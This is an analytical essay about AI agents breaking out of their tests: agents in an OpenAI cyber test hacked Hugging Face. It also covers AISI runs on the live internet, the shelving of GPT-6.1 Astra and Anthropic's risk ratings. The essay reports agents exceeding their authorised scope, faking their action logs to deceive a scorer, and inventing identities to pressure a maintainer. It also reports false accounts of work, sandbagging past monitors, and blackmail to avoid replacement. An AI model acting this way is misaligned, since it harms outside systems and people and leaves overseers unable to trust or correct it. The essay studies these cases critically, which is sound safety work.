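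An agent with a large computing budget soon took over from the first one and began handing out work. It sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The agents adopted words for claiming a shared resource or vetoing a plan. After one of them accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 set up digital signatures. Agents often followed these conventions sensibly, but one announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

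Some agents also gave up their chance of passing. The board needed experiments that would probably ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget left concluded "Sacrifice rational" after hesitating.

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed they could not simply submit the flag, because an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. The agents on the board therefore put most of their effort into fooling this scorer. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading.

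Agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of earlier test runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that somebody had left exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents got into the company's production servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join them. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

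The agents expected a scorer to check how they obtained their flags, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Any of them could have submitted the calculated flag and passed.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only because they had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI about its research systems, which agents were by then attacking too. The next day investigators found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and the two firms worked out that they had the same intruder. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

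There had been earlier signs. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the software service asking others to upload it. By 26 May agents had used such notes to reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams had seen some of this. In late June agents took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the service down. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability it had found, replaced the service with a fresh copy and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the new board appeared. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several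 warnings and failed to act on them.

### Inferring a motive

These models write out their reasoning before they act, in what developers call a chain of thought, and Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included it in raw form. OpenAI tries not to train on this text, because a model rewarded for respectable reasoning might simply learn to write respectable reasoning. The agents openly planned in their chains of thought to cheat the scorer. One of them supposed that "our thoughts aren't necessarily logged", and text is fairly good evidence of a writer's aims when the writer expects nobody to read it.

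The investigators took the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reason or reasons each one gave.

| Reason given for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
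| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. OpenAI instead describes the motive as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. The account by Wijk and colleagues fits the facts better, because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution and the board already had a method for calculating the flags. But the two aims overlap a good deal, since a record of another agent's attempt could help with either.

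The figures are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They had also caught it being too lenient in describing another agent's actions. That agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The transcripts are not fully reliable either, because agents had learned to fake entries in the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts contain such fakes, although all those the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents showed no sign of trying to fake their reasoning.

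Behaviour gives a partial check. The agent that handed out so much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's network might connect to the programs in the test. It sent others to look, they found no connection, and it appeared to lose interest in the attack. An attacker that cared about Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.)

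### Hostility, zeal or a bad test

Different people have interpreted these events as hostility, as too much zeal for an assigned goal, or as a failure by the humans who ran the test.

The case for hostility rests mainly on what the agents knew. In their transcripts, agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. One resolved the question by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts do not support Fortune's (2026) report, published in July before the investigators received them, that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. No agent told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

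There is much less evidence that the agents wanted to harm anyone. One agent called the attack malicious and took no part in it. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a third vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. The agents aimed most of their deception at automated checks, and the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

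On the second reading, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score. OpenAI's evidence from training supports this. Developers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar conduct more likely. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task during one of the training runs for the research model.

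Cotra called the incident a "major warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that there might be a simpler explanation: the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That is close, but the agents were not really pursuing the task they had been given. The instructions allowed them to use only the named flaw, and they tried to get a pass by other methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks. The reader's explanation also doesn't account for the agents that gave up their own score for others. OpenAI thinks this behavior also came from training, because it had taught its models to collaborate through an official tool and some went on to collaborate through unapproved channels.

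The third reading blames OpenAI, which set impossible tasks, removed the filters, gave thousands of agents a shared service and restarted the test after an alarm. OpenAI accepts part of this. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the company concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The bad set-up explains why the agents looked for a way round the test and how they got out, but not why nearly all the agents on the board joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds.

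### What would separate the readings

The three readings make different predictions about what the same agents would do under other conditions.

| Change to the test | Hostile agents | Overzealous agents | Well-meaning agents in a bad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a solution | Still attack outsiders | Attack much less often | Do not attack |
| A clear ban on touching outside systems | Ignore it or hide what they do | Mostly obey, unless the ban costs them a pass | Obey |
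| A chance to do damage that earns nothing | Take it | Pass it up | Pass it up |
| A harmful shortcut to a pass, on a system they know is real | Take it | Take it | Refuse |

There is some evidence about each row. For the first, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. That is hard to explain if the agents wanted to attack Hugging Face anyway.

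For the second row, OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model worked with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. This also counts against hostility, unless the model behaved better because the familiar set-up suggested that somebody was watching. The evidence for the third row is little more than an anecdote. One agent discovered that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines and decided against it because of the ethical risk, though it kept its stolen logins and continued looking around. The fourth row describes what happened in July, which is the main reason to doubt that the agents were well-meaning.

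Together, the evidence favours the second reading, with OpenAI's mistakes creating the conditions. The third row should still be tested in a proper experiment, because it bears most directly on how dangerous such a system would be elsewhere. METR has asked for investigations that would cover it. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught it to misbehave. Both questions were outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI. They also could not run experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and locked it away, even from its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it makes the best subject for such experiments unavailable.

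### Intent times capability, without malice

Singer's formula fits the July attack poorly. If intent means a wish to harm Hugging Face, the agents had almost none, because the damage was a side effect of pursuing another goal. The product of intent and capability is then close to zero, even though the company lost control of part of its systems. The formula was made for states, where a serious attack nearly always requires somebody to want it.

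One way to fix this is to widen the definition of intent to include an actor's willingness to harm others in pursuit of another goal. Criminal law similarly distinguishes people who aim to cause harm from people who cause it knowingly or recklessly, and judging by their reasoning, the agents are closer to the second group. Under this definition, the threat is no longer zero. But this kind of intent depends heavily on circumstances. It would be low for a model with a solvable task and high for the same model with an impossible one, so an analyst cannot reuse one score for the model.

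The two factors are also linked here. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent because persistence makes a model more capable, but persistence also kept the model going after it had run out of permitted methods. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. Cox's objection to multiplying averages therefore applies here too.

Even a complete list of Hugging Face's enemies would not have included these attackers, because they had no quarrel with the company and only guessed that it held something useful. Hugging Face might have done better to ask which of its data would help somebody pass a test. It also could not have told from the outside that the attackers bore it no malice, because it would have seen only stolen logins, misleading labels and hundreds of coordinated intruders. A foreign ministry that suffered the same attack from a rival state's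 laboratory would probably assume that the attack was hostile, and it would not have 1,300 transcripts from which to learn otherwise.

### The British runs with live internet access

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models, to compare two simulated networks. The agents had to break into the simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave them live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

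| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them. OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort. Repeating the experiment could easily produce much higher or lower rates.

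In that effort, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But this agent set out to deceive particular people, something the agents in the Hugging Face attack had mostly avoided and in one case vetoed.

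AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent's persistence in trying to solve the challenge. It also admits that it made mistakes. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, and nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. But some agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, which makes it harder to blame the set-up alone. OpenAI adds that the prompt said which networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not.

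AISI is unsure whether the agent understood that the people it wrote to were real. Models can make this kind of mistake. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, ran hacking exercises in which it told the models that they had no internet access. An error gave them access anyway, and the name of one fictional target happened to match a real website. A model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. As far as it could tell, it had done what the testers asked. Of all these cases, this one best fits the third reading.

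### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

A full simulation lets testers see how far an agent will go without exposing anybody to harm. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's own system card for GPT-6 Astra, its newer model, describes independent evaluations that used simulated attacks. Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software that they rely on. It aimed them at the maintainers of open-source projects and created fake identities, much as the Mythos 5 agent had done on the real internet. (Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has an interest in the subject.)

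This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to OpenAI's figures, which Socket quotes, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

Both findings could be right, because a model may keep to its limits in one test and break them in another. Comparing two models is harder still if testers count only completed attacks, since that count combines willingness with skill:

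share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

In a hypothetical example, a new model completes an attack in 30% of runs and an older one in 6%. The difference could come entirely from skill, if both models tried in 40% of runs but the new one succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the older one in 15%. It could also come entirely from willingness, if both succeeded every time they tried but the new model tried five times as often. Someone defending open-source software can use the count of completed attacks, since only those do damage. An analyst judging whether Astra is more willing than Sol to break the rules needs the share of runs in which each model tried.

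## Values: the assessments of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also have to separate a model's willingness from its skill when they decide whether to release it. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had done badly in tests of whether it was honest and kept to its instructions.

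Both companies have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour and from partial measurements of its internal workings, and then judge how much harm the model could do if they are wrong. How suspicious they should be before testing depends on a theoretical dispute that is older than either model.

### Why most goals might reward power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable system would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, almost regardless of what those goals were. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems would have reason to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off, because both would let it prove more theorems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and added that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost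 any final goal, so a system does not become kind just by becoming more intelligent.

Suppose, in a toy example, that a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which can lead to four others. If its goal ranks the five outcomes at random, there is a four in five chance that the top-ranked one requires it to keep running. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. But trained models do not act optimally, and developers do not choose goals at random. A developer who trains a system to accept shutdown is deliberately trying to give it a goal that ranks shutdown first.

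Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument as six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as science and persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do.

| Premise, to come true by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
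|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
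| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Conditional estimates like these require discipline, because estimating the sixth means assuming that five uncertain premises are true. Developers' tests bear most directly on the third premise. Raising its probability from 40% to 80% doubles the total to about 10%, and lowering it to 10% cuts the total to 1.3%. The premise also describes the main difficulty in testing a model, which is that a system with bad goals may still look attractive to use.

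Amodei's weaker claim, that unpredictable training may give some models dangerous aims, requires only intelligent agents that pursue plans coherently and are hard to control. It doesn't depend on power being useful. He rejects the stronger claim, that power-seeking is inevitable, because it assumes a machine that relentlessly pursues one narrow goal. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers find that models are psychologically messier than that. Models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and later training selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, in addition to what result to reach. Like most people, such a model might have reasons not to seize power.

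The agents in the Hugging Face attack fit Amodei's version better than the stronger one. They collected logins and took over servers as means to other goals, as Omohundro would have predicted. But one declined to delete Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, and others gave up their own score for the group. Amodei's picture of mixed motives may become less accurate if developers keep training models to persist at long and difficult tasks, because that training rewards results and could weaken whatever scruples a model picked up from human writing.

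### Anthropic's argument for "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the threat as a system that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue a goal on its own while hiding what it does. Anthropic is one place where this could happen. In its assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that its own staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data.

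Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 takes its rating from the company's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which makes eight claims. "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in nearly all situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in certain ones.

| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Ability |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Propensity |
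| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found is very unlikely | Propensity |
| Expected harm from undiscovered severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Propensity |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring and barriers |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from undiscovered pervasive misalignment | Monitoring and barriers |
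| The threat modelling is sufficient | Completeness of the analysis |
| The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Tampering by people |

Put simply, the models probably could not do much in secret and probably do not want to, and if Anthropic is wrong about both, it would probably still catch or contain the damage. (The last claim covers hidden goals that somebody builds in on purpose, including secret loyalties.)

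The claim about ability has been getting harder to defend. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic made the narrower claim that the model was not skilled enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about its goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before Opus 5.5, ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning and at finishing secret side tasks without being caught. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor. Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations.

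The argument therefore depends more on the claims about propensity. Anthropic gives four reasons why severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, a review of how it trained the models in question, and its tests of the finished models. It judges that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining moderate evidence in this way is reasonable if the pieces are independent, but these all depend to some extent on Anthropic being able to recognise a misaligned model. If it couldn't, its experience with earlier models would look just as reassuring.

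The main test of the finished model is an automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. For Mythos 5.1, the audit covered cooperation with misuse, misleading users, unhelpful refusals, cyberattacks outside the permitted scope and other worrying behaviour that the model started on its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scored better on the audit than any model before it. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that were hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, scenarios based on real incidents, and impossible tasks. The impossible tasks matter because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had mostly been stuck on tasks of that kind.

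The "low" rating concerns the model's own misalignment. In separate tests as a coding and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. This doesn't necessarily contradict the audit, because an obedient model may help malicious users without having malicious goals itself. Anthropic relies largely on other safeguards to deal with malicious users.

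Anthropic monitored its staff's real use of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 before release and caught both models occasionally working around safety classifiers. Opus 5 also tried to get past network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated what the user had authorised, and very rarely started copies of itself with permission checks turned off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and judged that the models were trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. It found no sandbagging and no openly malicious acts. A rate just under 0.01% could still mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million completions, but the pattern looks much more like the excessive zeal of the July agents than like planned misconduct.

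Anthropic considers catastrophe less likely from an outside company's use of Claude than from its own, even though it has less control over outside use. Within Anthropic, models may help build their successors or handle their security. Anthropic is less confident about preventing harm from outside use, however, and calls its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work.

Its three main lines of defence can also fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is secretly hostile, a 20% chance that it has strong covert abilities, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail against it. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 0.4% chance of disaster. But a model with strong covert abilities is better at hiding hostility from testers and at evading monitors. If 15% of such models are secretly hostile and the safeguards fail against them 80% of the time, the chance of disaster is 0.2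 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 2.4%, six times as high, even if the overall figures of 5%, 20% and 40% stay the same. The first limitation Anthropic lists in its own assessment is that the model's covert abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

### From "very low" to "low"

In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low", mainly because it judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating, and saw no new alignment problems. By September the rating had risen to "low". Anthropic explained in the Mythos 5.1 card that it had become less certain because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

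The change therefore reflects Anthropic's lower confidence in its evidence, not a worse result for Opus 5.5, which did better in the audit than Opus 5 had. Incidents outside the audit had persuaded Anthropic that the evidence was less reliable than it had thought. Its response was probably right, just as a school that discovers a leaked exam should trust the next set of marks less, even if they are higher.

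The size of the change is hard to judge because "low" and "very low" have no published probabilities. Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when a later section gave it as "very low". That difference, a minor changelog correction in June, was the main news about Anthropic's alignment risk by September. Stelling and colleagues found the same vagueness in developers' safety frameworks.

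The rating is also based on slightly old evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report covers events only up to 15 July. The AISI runs in which Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions came later, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of those runs when it published the report.

### What outsiders checked

Anthropic names METR and a company called Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran it on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR says it did not try to assess the model's alignment. It worked without pay and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved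 the final text.

METR's work is relevant to the rating because a model that cannot replace Anthropic's researchers has fewer ways to sabotage or take over their work. But this supports the part of the argument about the model's ability to do so, and the part about its propensity is more doubtful.

Anthropic has allowed more outside scrutiny of alignment at other times. For example, the UK's AISI contributed to the alignment assessment of Opus 5. The August risk report had no external review of this kind, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request one. Mowshowitz wants the Trust to do so next time. Anthropic had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors in the reasoning but is hardly independent when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

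### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's standard for GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's conduct in ordinary work more than catastrophic risk. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. Engadget reports in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the model used outside tools and services without asking.

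Much less is public about this decision than about Anthropic's. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the newspaper did not identify them, so it is unclear how far the model fell short of the standard. It is also unclear what "deceptive" covers. A model that says it ran a test it never ran may be lying, or it may have lost track of what it did. One way to tell would be to check whether the errors mostly make the model look better, and whether its reasoning shows that it knew the truth.

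Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports one improvement in the model, which was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits against letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI faced the same trade-off with the persistent research model behind most of the July attack. Commercial pressure mostly favours persistence, because users pay for it and notice when it is missing, but may not notice when an agent exceeds its authority.

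These findings contain no evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra wanted power or wished anyone harm. Its false reports may still be more serious than its overstepping. When an agent admits that it exceeded its authority, a user can undo the damage and a developer can correct the training. Without reliable reports from the agent, they lose one of the easiest ways to discover the problem.

There is more published evidence about its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was also harder to monitor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it did so undetected,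 and when they asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors. The model was following instructions in these tests, so the results show what it is able to do. They still make the lower number of flags somewhat less reassuring, because monitors can't flag behaviour they fail to detect.

In an external test, AISI evaluated GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. The model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some tests it continued even after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Greater skill may explain much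 of the increase, but it cannot explain why the model took actions it had recognised as out of scope.

OpenAI now plans to look for the cause of the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra and to use training that rewards the correct behaviour. It will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. If OpenAI rewards good results on the tests that exposed the problems, the next version will probably do better on those tests whether or not it has become more honest. OpenAI would need new tests to find out whether it has.

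Shelving the release also doesn't settle how the company uses the model internally. If Anthropic is right that internal use is more likely than release to lead to catastrophe, withholding a model from customers removes the smaller part of that danger and mainly protects them from an unreliable agent.

### Models that recognise tests

All of these test results could mislead if models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Developers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and it has been increasing. During one OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

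Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in the model's internal states as well as in what the model writes. An investigator with tools for reading those states goes through each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it chose to do. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Opus 5.5 reached that score in 36% of transcripts and Opus 5 in 32%. Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released later, reached it in 43%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate in the Mythos 5.2 card of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

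Researchers have found that other models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers did not assign the runs to these two groups, so belief may not explain the whole difference. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by changing how aware the model was of being tested. Covert rule-breaking became less common when the model was more aware of the test and more common when it was less aware.

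How much this matters for Opus 5.5 depends on the kind of misalignment. Suppose first that the model is merely overzealous, and that recognising a test prevented all of its bad behaviour in the 36% of transcripts where this happened. If the other 64% are otherwise similar, the true rate of bad behaviour is about 1.6 times the measured rate (1 divided by 0.64). That error would be tolerable because the measured rates are low.

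For a model that deliberately hides hostile goals, the error could be much larger. If one model in ten is hostile, and an audit exposes 90% of hostile models and never condemns a good one, a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being hostile. If hostile models usually recognise the audit and behave well, so that it exposes only 20% of them, that chance is 8.2%, hardly better than the original 10%. Passing an audit is therefore good evidence that a model isn't careless, but much weaker evidence that it isn't skilfully hiding hostile goals.

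Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI cautioned that GPT-6 Astra might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. A model may attack more freely if it thinks its targets aren't real. AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. That was reasonable, because Irregular's exercises had already shown that a model can mistake a real website for part of a test.

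Developers have some ways to deal with models that recognise tests. They can suppress the internal signs of awareness and run the test again, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then behaved worse. They can build tests from real incidents, so that fewer details give the test away. They can also monitor models in actual use, where a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would have to suspect one almost all the time to keep behaving well. Monitoring seems the strongest of these for frequent misbehaviour. It helps less with a model that is waiting for one rare opportunity, because such a model would also behave well for months.

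### Lessons from ape language

The best-known criticism of these experiments is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI. It compares research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, some researchers thought she had invented a word. Later analysis of film of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, suggested that he was mostly responding to cues from his teachers.

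Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in much of the work on scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, describe models in terms of human motives, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Many experiments have no control condition to show how often a model does the same thing when it has nothing to gain. In some, the researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and then reported that it had ignored other considerations. A model that appears to scheme may simply be imitating the thousands of stories about treacherous machines in its training data.

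These are good objections to claims about what models want, but they are weaker as reassurance, because an agent with working logins does the same damage whether it is playing a villain or is one. The evidence has also changed since 2025. Nobody gave the July agents a scenario that led obviously to breaking into Hugging Face, and their message board was mostly about unsolved tasks, which provides something like the comparison that Summerfield and colleagues found missing. In AISI's own runs, a year after its researchers had urged caution about such claims, models invented identities and pressured a real software maintainer.

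Their criticism, that bad behaviour in an artificial scenario doesn't show that a model has bad goals, applies equally to inferring good goals from good behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic can't dismiss unfavourable results as artificial and still rely on favourable ones, and its wider use of realistic scenarios suggests that it knows this.

### Developers as their own judges

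Both decisions came from companies grading their own products. Anthropic chose the tests for Opus 5.5, ran most of them, wrote the scale and gave the grade, and it earns money when the grade is good enough. The main worry is that a company will mislead itself, rather than tamper with results. It can stop investigating once the answer is acceptable, or describe a failure as zeal because zeal sounds easier to fix. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, written after that model's release earlier in the year, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but thought the process behind it was breaking down and might not get the right answer for Opus 5.

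The companies have some evidence in their favour. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent models, and it made its own rating worse though no law required this. OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference. An admission is more believable when it costs a company money than when it helps the company sell something. But OpenAI also had to protect its reputation after a summer of break-ins, so it may have sacrificed less than it seems.

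Outside assessors would need three things to make a convincing check: access to the transcripts and internal measurements, freedom to choose their own questions, and the right to publish their findings without the developer editing them. Wijk and colleagues had a fair degree of that access in August and learned a good deal about motive in six days. METR spent longer on Opus 5.5, but its agreement with Anthropic was to assess AI research and development.

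## Rogue users: the biology trial with novices

Separately from misalignment, Anthropic assesses the danger that an obedient model will help a mass murderer. It does this by asking what people without rare expertise could do with the model's help.

The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn techniques that biologists use to build viruses, and half of them had help from AI. All the materials were harmless.

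### Motive without skill

Amodei worries that AI could give people who want to commit mass murder the skill they now lack. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned some 25 years ago that new technologies would let individuals cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials.

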